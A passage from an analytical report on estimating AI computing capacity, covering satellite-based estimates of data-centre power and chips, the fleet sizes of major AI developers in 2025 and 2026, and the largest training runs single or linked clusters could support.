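Sceptics doubt this step most. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, argued that the number and type of chips and their power use are difficult to extract from satellite images. Chip type is the hardest to determine because it can't be seen in a photograph of a roof.

If a company has disclosed its chips, Epoch AI works from them to the power:

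IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Otherwise it has to go the other way:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100e = number of chips × 8-bit FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

For Nvidia's GB200 system the server overhead is about 1.53 and the IT overhead 1.14, which multiply to about 1.74.

Epoch AI's figures for one building at Abilene provide a check on this method. Suppose an analyst knew only that the building's IT power was 103 megawatts and that it held GB200s, whose GPUs use up to 1.2 kilowatts each. Each GPU would need 1.2 × 1.74 = 2.09 kilowatts of IT power, so the building would have enough power for about 49,300 of them. Epoch AI's figure is 50,000. At 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU, 49,300 GPUs are equivalent to 125,000 H100e, compared with Epoch AI's 127,000.

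Had the 103 megawatts come from counting fans, the analyst would also have to carry the factor of 1.4 through the calculation:

| | Low (÷ 1.4) | Central | High (× 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 74 MW | 103 MW | 144 MW |
| GPUs | 35,000 | 49,300 | 69,000 |
| H100e | 89,000 | 125,000 | 174,000 |

The table assumes the analyst is right about the chip. Suppose the computing power per megawatt could also be off by a factor of 1.3 (an invented figure), with the same 80% confidence. At worst, the two errors run in the same direction and multiply to 1.82. Independent errors often partly cancel, so the usual way to combine them is to add the squares of their logarithms, which gives e^√((ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.3)²), or about 1.53. This widens the 80% range to 81,000–191,000 H100e.

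In practice, a wrong guess about the chip can cause a much larger error than that. Epoch AI expects each of Google's five planned Omaha buildings to have 79 megawatts of IT power, but its estimates of their computing capacity vary tenfold because it assumes a newer generation of Google's TPU chips in each later building. It estimates 40,000 H100e for the first building, 111,000 for the third and about 401,000 for the fifth, due in 2028.

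Epoch AI infers the chip type from estimates of which chips each company owned at the time, assuming that chips enter use one quarter after they are sold. This works well for a company that buys mostly one product, but it is less reliable for a landlord with several tenants or a site that opened while its owner was switching chip generations. A few of the ownership estimates themselves come from analysis of data centres, which could make the reasoning circular, but Epoch AI says it excludes those when it estimates a site.

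### How the early forecasts turned out

Forecasts made from the same evidence can now be checked. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed five American sites that would probably pass 1 gigawatt of total facility power between January and July 2026. By late November, two of them, Amazon's New Carlisle campus and Colossus 2, had clearly done so. Abilene was due to pass 1 gigawatt in July, but the six buildings that Oracle confirmed total 882 megawatts, so it has done so only if at least one of its last two buildings is running.

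Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, which was borderline in the forecast, had 636 megawatts of IT power. Even at a peak PUE of 1.4, the site's total power would be only 890 megawatts.

In June 2026 Epoch AI ranked Meta's Prometheus as the largest AI data centre in the world by computing capacity, with 760,000 H100e at the end of May. In November Prometheus was not among Epoch AI's five largest sites, the smallest of which had 637,000 H100e. Epoch AI must therefore have lowered its estimate or started to count the site differently, although it had presented the record as an observation.

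Other forecasts were more accurate. The 2025 article forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100e in 2026, close to the latest estimate of 1.475 million. It put the opening of the first Fairwater building in Wisconsin in March 2026, and Microsoft gave the opening date as 16 April. It put the completion of that site in September 2027, but the date is now May 2028 under the revised design. Forecasts for buildings that already have roofs and coolers are more trustworthy than forecasts for bare land.

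### Five hundred supercomputers and a projection for 2030

Before satellite work on this scale began, researchers relied mostly on what owners disclosed. Pilz and colleagues used company announcements, news reports and existing lists to compile a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. Each system had to be on one continuous campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when it started. The dataset covered an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity in such systems.

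The growth rates come from a smaller group of 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating. Their performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling about every nine months. More chips and better chips contributed equally, since the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, and 1.6 × 1.6 is about 2.5. Hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and power by a factor of 2.0. Company-owned systems grew faster than public ones, and industry's share of the total rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

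Pilz and colleagues give a 90% interval of 2.4 to 2.7 for the growth in performance, which reflects the scatter among the systems they found but not the systems they missed. They found only about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs, and Google publishes little about its TPUs, so the true top ten may have been different in some years.

The dataset's figure for the American share is close to a later estimate from customs records, though the two measure slightly different things. The dataset put 75% of performance in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the later estimate, in which 72% of the AI computing capacity since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

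Pilz and colleagues also projected their trends to June 2030. The table compares estimates for Colossus 2 with the levels that the leading system would have reached by November 2026 if growth had been steady from March 2025 towards that projection. The cost for Colossus 2 is based on Epoch AI's standard figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks.

| | March 2025 | On the path, November 2026 | Colossus 2, November 2026 | Projection, June 2030 |
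|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 | 415,000 | about 584,000 | 2 million |
| Power | 300 MW | 880 MW | 1,246 MW (IT only) | 9 GW |
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 2.0 × 10^20 | 8.6 × 10^20 | about 1.5 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^22 |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | $20 billion | about $32 billion | $200 billion |

The actual figures are ahead of the projection on every line, by 40% to 70%. This lead is too large to be explained only by counting Colossus 2 as one machine, though its several buildings may not all work as one. Epoch AI finds that since 2024 the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power every ten months. If power keeps growing at that pace, the largest site would reach 9 gigawatts in the spring of 2029, more than a year earlier than projected.

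The sites now under construction suggest slower growth. The largest that Epoch AI expected in its November ranking was Fairwater in Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. The path to 9 gigawatts would be at about 2,330 megawatts by then, so the current lead over that path would be gone. A company could still announce and build a larger site before that date, since some of these sites have gone from bare land to full operation in under two years. The 9-gigawatt projection looks reasonable for now, and neither the current lead nor the list of known sites is a strong reason to change it much.

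### What stays out of sight

The satellite database covered 13 sites and about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025. On 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% (Epoch AI's 90% interval is 30% to 79%). If 46% is right, the world has about 2.2 times as much capacity as the database contains. The interval implies a range of 1.3 to 3.3 times, so adding up known sites is a poor way to estimate the world total.

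The missing half probably differs from the half in the database. Epoch AI mostly includes sites that will have at least about 100 megawatts of IT power when complete. Smaller sites are also harder to find, because they may occupy ordinary commercial buildings with no distinctive equipment outside. Some large buildings are difficult too, such as those of Amazon's standard design, which have no obvious cooling fans outside and can each hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, but its cooling model currently cannot handle them.

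Outside the United States, paper records are often thinner, so analysts rely more on satellite images. One example is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists at 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100e. The analysts looked at the fans to decide which buildings were working. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the image. In March 2026 the analysts also saw what appeared to be water vapour above the towers of one building but none above those of another, where a crane was still standing. They didn't count the second building until May, when its fans left coloured smears and cars were parked outside.

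An analyst can tell from spinning fans that something inside is producing heat, but not how many racks are full. To estimate that, Epoch AI uses a reported occupancy rate of about 76%, which is for the wider Horinger district rather than Huawei's own buildings. If Huawei's halls are full, the site could have about a third more computing capacity than the estimate, or some 107,000 H100e. Epoch AI bases the next building's opening date on a local government notice that the building had passed a completion check, and assumes that installing servers takes three months.

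The choice of chip matters even more. Epoch AI assumes that the campus uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, which give it about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,240 at Abilene. That assumption is safe for a Huawei site but less safe for a slightly larger campus in the same region, which Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts at 221 megawatts and 108,000 H100e. The analysts think that the chips there are also Ascend 910Cs and that they "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. But Epoch AI also estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing capacity through 2025. If the campus held Nvidia chips as efficient as those in Abilene, it would look the same from above, but its 221 megawatts would support about 270,000 H100e.

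## Estimating a developer's whole fleet from power, sales and spending

Other companies own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so even a complete map of the world's data centres would not show how much computing capacity either developer has. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and some of that capacity was rented out. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). OpenAI's finance chief calls this policy of renting "partnering rather than owning" (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*).

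Google and Meta own most of their chips but divide them between their AI labs (Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs) and other businesses, such as cloud rental and advertising.

The estimate should therefore cover a developer's working fleet rather than the chips it owns. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) models the working fleet of each of five developers, starting from the company's electrical power, spending, chip purchases or known sites, depending on what the company has disclosed.

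### OpenAI's fleet from its power

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its total capacity for several years. Friar gives 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025.

To convert these figures into chips, an analyst must first decide whether the gigawatts measure IT power or the power of whole facilities. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that they measure IT power, the figure technology companies usually quote. In the other 10% of cases, its model divides them by a PUE between 1.1 and 1.7 to get IT power. The model also allows for rounding of up to 50 megawatts either way and for a small error in OpenAI's own total. The central estimate is 1,950 megawatts of IT power.

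Epoch AI then has to assume which chips used that power. In 2025 OpenAI rented mostly Nvidia chips, on contracts lasting several years, so the chips it added each year probably resembled the mix Nvidia sold that year. Epoch AI therefore divides the added power among chip types in proportion to how much power all the chips sold of each type would need. If Nvidia sold a million chips needing 1,500 watts each and a million needing 1,000, then 60% of the added power would go to the first type.

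The mix matters because newer chips do more with each watt. An H100 accounts for about 1,275 watts of server power, or 1,450 watts with the factor of 1.14 for other IT equipment, so one megawatt supports about 690 of them. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but has the capacity of 2.53 H100s, so one megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e. OpenAI's fleet also included some older and less efficient A100s, and in Epoch AI's model it averages about 890:

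1,950 MW × 890 H100e per MW ≈ 1.74 million H100e

The 90% interval is 1.25 to 2.19 million. Assuming that all 1.9 gigawatts powered GB200s would give 2.3 million, about a third more than the central estimate. The change of chips is also why OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold from 2023 to 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, while its power grew 9.5-fold.

### The same fleet from its spending

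OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The conversion to chips is:

H100e = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

The estimate has to use the spending rate at the end of the year, because OpenAI's fleet grew quickly during 2025 and the full-year total reflects its average size. If spending grew smoothly by a factor of 16.3 ÷ 6.8 = 2.4 a year, it rose from an annual rate of about $10.2 billion at the start of 2025 to about $24.4 billion at the end.

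Epoch AI's spending model gives 1.64 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. On the assumption of smooth growth, that corresponds to a price of about $1.70 an hour:

$24.4 billion ÷ ($1.70 × 8,760) ≈ 1.64 million H100e

That price is plausible. An August 2025 survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis implied $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour on long rentals, and OpenAI would have signed some of its contracts earlier, when prices were higher. Putting the full-year $16.3 billion into the formula would have given only 1.09 million H100e.

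### How much the agreement proves

The two estimates differ by only 6%, which is evidence for both because their errors would be largely unrelated. The power estimate doesn't depend on rental prices, and the spending estimate depends little on the chip mix. Both could be badly wrong only if their errors happened to be similar in size and direction.

Still, the agreement between the power and spending estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two are not fully independent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reads OpenAI's gigawatts as IT power partly because that reading fits the spending estimate better. If the gigawatts were instead facility power, with a PUE of 1.4, the power method would give about 1.25 million H100e, which is still inside the spending model's interval. By a rough calculation from that interval, the spending result is a little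 less than twice as likely under the IT reading as under the facility reading, which is too small a difference to outweigh good independent reasons for preferring the facility reading.

The power figure and the cloud bill also seem to leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks these chips could equal up to about a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet.

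The two methods agree much less closely for the end of 2024. The power method gives 384,000 H100e (276,000 to 485,000) and the spending method gives 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000). Rounding matters more for 2024, since 50 megawatts is 8% of 0.6 gigawatts but less than 3% of 1.9. Price is probably the larger problem. Assuming smooth growth, the spending estimate implies $2.30 per H100e-hour, and a price of about $3 would lower it to the power estimate. H100 rentals cost roughly $3 an hour in 2023, so contracts left over from that year could explain much of the gap. Growth concentrated late in 2025 would also narrow the gap, because OpenAI would then have been spending less at the start of the year. Epoch AI relies on the power method for both years because it needs fewer such assumptions.

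Nvidia's annual report is a weak third check. It says that "one AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, contributed a "meaningful amount" of revenue through cloud providers. Nvidia did not define "meaningful", but companies often name customers that make up at least 10% of revenue, and 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of everything Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

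### Anthropic, from a rival's memo

The best figure for Anthropic's power at the end of 2025 comes from its competitor OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a motive to understate the number, since the two companies were competing on several fronts while each pursued a possible share sale (Quartz, 2026). Epoch AI therefore allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

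Anthropic's chips are also more varied. Epoch AI assumes that just over half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, at about 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia and Google chips at about 977. The blend is 865:

1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The 90% interval is 842,000 to 1.72 million. Most of that width comes from the memo. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

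Known sites help rule out very low fleet estimates. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e, and Amazon is widely reported to have built it for Anthropic. Amazon's Mississippi campus had about another 200,000 H100e, and Anthropic is its likely user. Epoch AI concludes that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e at these two sites, not counting the Nvidia and Google chips it rented elsewhere.

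Spending matches the power figures less closely. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although the memo puts its power at about 74% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, that its chips may have been cheaper, or that the two figures are based on different accounting methods.

Anthropic's later share-sale filing makes it less likely that late growth is the whole explanation. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that $5.6 billion of this fell in the second quarter, which leaves $3.3 billion for the first, or about $13 billion a year. If spending was rising, the rate at the end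 of December was no higher than that, so 1.19 million H100e would have cost at most $1.27 an hour each. Anthropic could have paid that little for Trainium and Google chips, which tend to be cheaper than Nvidia's. Otherwise, its fleet was smaller than the memo implies.

The growth rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024, which would mean that its fleet grew almost sixfold in a year. But the earlier figure is based on spending and the later one on power, so some of that growth may be due to the change of method.

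### Chips sold and chips running

For Google and Meta, the estimates start from chip purchases. Epoch AI infers these largely from the revenue of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs. These sellers record revenue when they deliver the hardware, sometimes to a firm that assembles servers. A chip may then spend months in assembly, storage or installation before it starts running, a delay called the deployment lag.

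There is little good data on how long AI chips take to install. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents them out, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year said it happened "within weeks". Epoch AI assumes a lag of one and a half to six months.

Even a short lag matters when sales are growing fast. If the total number of chips sold grows by a factor *g* each year, and every chip takes *L* years to start working, then:

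share of sold chips that are running = *g*^(−*L*)

The world's stock of AI computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025. With *g* = 3, 76% of the sold capacity is running if the lag is one quarter, and 58% if it is two. Epoch AI's figures are similar. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if the lag was one quarter and about 12 million if it was two. Counting all sold chips as running therefore overestimates a developer's fleet, especially for the fastest-growing companies.

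Applying one typical lag to every chip can cause the opposite error, underestimating the share of chips in use. Epoch AI gives the extreme case in which a third of chips start work almost at once and the other two-thirds wait a year. If the stock triples annually, 56% of it is running (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3). Assuming a one-year lag for every chip would give 33%.

The lag also changes with events. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months after delivery. Such a problem eventually shows up in the sales figures, because customers stop buying chips they cannot install.

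Sales data also contains ordinary mistakes. Until April 2026, Epoch AI's ownership figures counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which added about 1 million H100e, or 5%, to the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026).

### The AI labs inside Google and Meta

Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly three-quarters of it in TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that 3.42 million H100e, or 69%, was running, after allowing for deployment lag. DeepMind's share is harder to estimate.

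Google's finance chief has said that around half of its machine-learning capacity served Google Cloud in 2025. That half includes chips rented to outside customers such as Anthropic, but it also includes most business use of Gemini, DeepMind's main model. Epoch AI therefore estimates DeepMind's share of each half separately:

(50% × 35%) + (50% × 57%) = 46%

The 35% and 57% are mostly judgement. Epoch AI thinks Google sold less AI to businesses than OpenAI or Anthropic did, so these sales probably used less than half of the cloud chips. DeepMind competes for the other half with advertising, search, maps and self-driving cars. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that consists mainly of shared AI research, which suggests that DeepMind's share is large, though the figure includes salaries and some unrelated costs.

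DeepMind's share of the total could be from 32% to 67%, which gives 1.58 million H100e with an interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's capacity. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because adding inference for consumers could push DeepMind above half of the total and leave no room for Google's other internal uses. The finance chief also did not specify whether "half" referred to power, money or computing capacity.

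Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e, of which about 1.72 million were running. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs used 52% of the running compute, with a range of 33% to 81%. Adding about 91,000 H100e of rented capacity brings the lab's total to roughly 1 million H100e. Much of the remaining compute runs the recommender systems behind Meta's advertising business, which brings in over $200 billion a year.

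Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business" rather than generative AI. This doesn't show that recommenders got most of the chips, because the core business also includes spending on things other than AI. Suppose 70% of the spending was on AI and 51% was on the core business. The 30% not spent on AI would all count towards the core business, leaving as little as 21% for recommenders. That 21% is 30% of the AI spending, and the rest could have gone to generative AI.

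The other evidence is limited. Some analysts said on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommender systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the capacity Meta added in 2025 to the lab. At least one figure for 2024 is reliable. Meta said it would train frontier models on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which was nearly a fifth of its estimated running fleet, so the lab's share was probably at least that large.

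### Five fleets at the end of 2025

SpaceXAI, the AI developer formerly called xAI, is the easiest of the five to estimate because it used few chips outside its parent company's two large sites. Colossus 1 and the first cluster at Colossus 2 total 554,000 H100e. Epoch AI adds about 61,000 for other sites and rented chips, which brings the total to 615,000, the figure in its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also allows for a one-in-three chance that part of the next cluster was already running, which raises the estimate to 635,000.

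| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | High ÷ low | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 | A rival's memo and known sites |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
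| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 1.3 | Known sites and company filings |

If the errors in the estimates are independent, the intervals imply a probability of only about 60% that OpenAI had a larger fleet than DeepMind, and about 90% that it had a larger fleet than Anthropic. Epoch AI is more confident than this that OpenAI's fleet was larger than Anthropic's, partly because OpenAI had raised much more money in 2025.

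The definitions also differ slightly between companies. Anthropic's total includes the chips that cloud companies use to serve its models to their customers, because Anthropic pays for them, while OpenAI's total leaves out the equivalent chips at Microsoft. Epoch AI thinks that choices like this could change either company's figure by 10% to 25%.

The five central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's running capacity if the lag was one quarter, or just over half if it was two. Much of the world's AI hardware was therefore doing other work, such as running recommenders, video generators or the models of smaller developers.

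### Updating the estimates for 2026

These fleets are now much larger. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. If spending grew smoothly from the 2025 total, it would reach an annual rate of about $83 billion by the end of December, enough to pay for 5.6 million H100e at last year's $1.70 an hour. Some forecasters expected in the spring that OpenAI would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by then. If everything added since 2025 were GB300s, at about 1,140 H100e per megawatt, the whole fleet would be 5.3 to 6.4 million H100e. Epoch AI expected roughly fourfold growth, to about 7 million, which would require chips more efficient than GB300s or more than 6 gigawatts. All of these numbers are based on plans or forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement among the 2025 estimates.

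The power method will also become harder to apply to OpenAI as its chips become more varied. OpenAI has agreed to rent 457 megawatts of AMD capacity over six years, according to Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026). Friar's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026) reports the first measured results from Jalapeño, a chip designed for OpenAI's own workloads. Contracted power can also be mistaken for power in use. OpenAI announced in April, in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), that it had already passed its target of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, but most of that capacity was not yet running.

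The main difficulty in estimating Anthropic's fleet is knowing what it pays for compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. At a long-term price of $1.30 per H100e-hour, that would pay for about 3.5 million H100e. But *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about $5 billion of the quarter's bill was for short-term capacity, which *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes as more expensive. Google's recent rental of 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX works out at about $4.50 per H100e-hour, which suggests how much more expensive it could be. If half of Anthropic's spending went on capacity at that price, the total would buy only about 2.3 million H100e.

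An estimate based on projected power falls between those two figures. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a forecast that Anthropic will grow from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026. Smooth growth would have taken it to about 3.1 gigawatts by mid-August, or 2.7 million H100e at last year's efficiency. But the forecast may refer to the power drawn by whole facilities, not just their IT equipment. Parekh describes a planned Anthropic site in Louisiana that will draw 330 megawatts to provide 245 megawatts of usable computing. At that ratio, 5 gigawatts would include only 3.7 gigawatts of IT power.

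SpaceXAI's fleet has grown more slowly than the sites of its parent, SpaceX, because SpaceX now rents out much of their capacity. Epoch AI estimated that about 1.1 million H100e remained for SpaceXAI in mid-2026. Epoch AI's late-November estimate put Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100e. Subtracting the 280,000 that Google rents would leave at most about 1.2 million, some of which Anthropic and the startup Reflection rent.

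DeepMind's fleet has probably grown a lot too. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, equal to more than half of Google's entire TPU fleet nine months earlier. Some of those chips may be for Anthropic, which has started buying TPUs for its own data centres, and Google expected just over half of its capacity to go to its cloud business in 2026. The estimate for Meta's lab is no easier to update, because Meta has been renting more chips from other companies and may start renting out some of its own. Its purchases are therefore becoming a poorer guide to what the lab can use.

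## The largest training run a cluster could carry

A developer rarely puts its whole fleet on one job, so the size of the fleet does not tell an outsider how large a single training run could be. For one cluster, the calculation needs four numbers:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a convenient test. Leaked data that SemiAnalysis examined suggests that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. At their combined peak of about 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, those chips would have done 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days. The usual estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third of that, which is a normal utilisation for a large training run. But the usual estimate probably relies on the same leak, so the match shows only that the numbers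 are consistent.

### Two worked cases

A chip's peak speed depends on the precision of its arithmetic. Training software stores most of its numbers in either 16 or 8 bits. A chip can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, but 8-bit numbers are less precise, and engineers have to keep the rounding errors from spoiling the model.

The first case is 100,000 H100s, roughly what the leading sites had in mid-2024. At 16-bit precision the peak is 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. With 40% utilisation and three months (7.8 million seconds), the result is:

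100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

The second is 220,000 GB300s, the size of each batch that Musk scheduled for Colossus 2 in autumn 2026. At 8-bit precision the peak is 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. With 35% utilisation and 90 days:

220,000 × 5 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^27 FLOP

The second run is ten times as large but uses only 2.2 times as many chips. Newer chips contribute a factor of about 2.5 and the change of precision another factor of 2, while lower utilisation slightly reduces the gain.

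### How far the answer can move

The factor of 2 from 8-bit arithmetic is the least certain part of the estimate. Meta reported about 400 trillion operations per second per H100 when it trained Llama 3 405B in 16-bit arithmetic, and 390 trillion per GPU when it trained a later model, Llama 4 Behemoth, in 8-bit. The comparison is imperfect because Behemoth uses only part of its parameters for each token, which makes it harder to keep chips busy. But Meta got no visible gain in speed from a format that doubles the chip's peak speed. The 390 trillion is about 20% of the H100's 8-bit peak, close to the 19% in Nvidia's report on its own training software. The 35% in the second case is therefore optimistic.

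Precision also affects what a FLOP total means. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes a method that counts operations without weighting them by precision. If a developer switches to 8-bit arithmetic and does twice as many operations, the run is counted as twice as large, even though the model may not learn twice as much from it.

Published utilisation figures usually describe a job while it is running, so estimates of a cluster's largest run need a separate allowance for stoppages. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 220,000 GPUs would have one every 13 or 14 minutes. If each stopped the whole job for ten minutes, the cluster would lose over 40% of its time. Engineers avoid this with spare machines and software that drops a failed server and carries on. Meta kept Llama 3 training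 for more than 90% of those 54 days. An allowance of 10% is reasonable for a well-run job, though few developers have published figures for clusters of more than 100,000 chips.

The length of a run matters at least as much. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumes that training runs could last from two to nine months. The table changes one assumption of the second case at a time.

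| 220,000 GB300s | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 90 days, 8-bit, 35% utilisation | 3.0 × 10^27 |
| 16-bit at 40% | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| 8-bit at 19% | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 10% of the time lost to failures | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| Two months | 2.0 × 10^27 |
| Nine months | 9.0 × 10^27 |

Two months at 19% with 10% lost to failures would give just under 10^27. The same chips could therefore support runs that differ in compute by a factor of nine, even if the chip count is correct. Few developers would choose nine months, because a competitor could release a better model in the meantime and the chips would be unavailable for anything else.

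The same formula can be used to check Epoch AI's projection that the largest run a campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support is between 10^28 and 3 × 10^29 FLOP. A gigawatt of IT power is enough for about 450,000 GB300s at 2.2 kilowatts each. On the assumptions of the second case, they could do 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days or about 1.9 × 10^28 in nine months. Present chips could therefore reach the lower figure, but the upper one would require nine months, 5 gigawatts and chips that do about three times as much per watt, which is plausible for 2030 but not for 2026.

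### Training across several sites

These figures are upper limits for a training run at one site. A developer could exceed them by spreading a run over several sites, if the links between them are good enough.

The most direct way is to give each site its own copies of the model and combine their changes after every step, as groups of chips already do within a cluster. The traffic is easy to estimate for Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and Meta used about 16 million tokens per step:

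6 × 405 × 10^9 × 16 × 10^6 ≈ 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP per step

At 400 trillion operations per second each, 16,000 GPUs need about 6 seconds for that. If a second site of the same size trained alongside the first, each would have to send 405 billion numbers to the other at the end of every step. At 4 bytes each, the numbers come to 1.6 terabytes, or 13 terabits. Sending them in one second would take roughly the full capacity of one optical fibre, and long-distance cables often contain hundreds of fibres.

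If the chips sat idle during that second, each step would take 7 seconds instead of 6, and the two sites together would do 1.7 times the work of one. Software can reduce this idle time by sending the first changes while the chips are still computing the rest. Distance itself adds little delay, because a signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about 5 milliseconds.

Training a model with ten times as many parameters and steps half as long would require a link of 260 terabits per second, or about twenty fibres at full capacity. The network inside a cluster has far more capacity than that. Meta trained Llama 3 on a network that ran at 400 gigabits per second per GPU, and at that speed the connections of 100,000 GPUs add up to 40,000 terabits per second. This is why developers keep the pieces of each copy of a model within one site and send only the combined changes between sites.

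Adding sites also adds copies of the model, so each training step processes more tokens. Beyond some point, a larger step improves the model little more than a smaller one would, and part of the extra computation is wasted but still counted in the FLOP total.

Developers can also exchange changes less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before the sites exchange changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, the 13 terabits for Llama 3 would have to be sent every 50 minutes instead of every 6 seconds, and an ordinary connection could carry them. The first tests showed little loss of quality, but the models had less than half a billion parameters, about a thousandth of the size of Llama 3 405B. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because it needs less network traffic.

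Several developers have said they train across sites or intend to. Google wrote in its 2023 report on Gemini 1.0 that it had trained the largest version synchronously across groups of 4,096 TPUs in multiple data centres. OpenAI indicated at the launch of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 that it had pretrained the model in more than one data centre at once. Microsoft announced later that year that it was linking its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia with a dedicated network so that they could share training jobs. None of the three has said how much the distance reduces efficiency. SpaceX reportedly had trouble joining Colossus 1 to campuses just over ten miles away, which suggests that training across sites is harder than the arithmetic above implies, at least when the sites have different chips.

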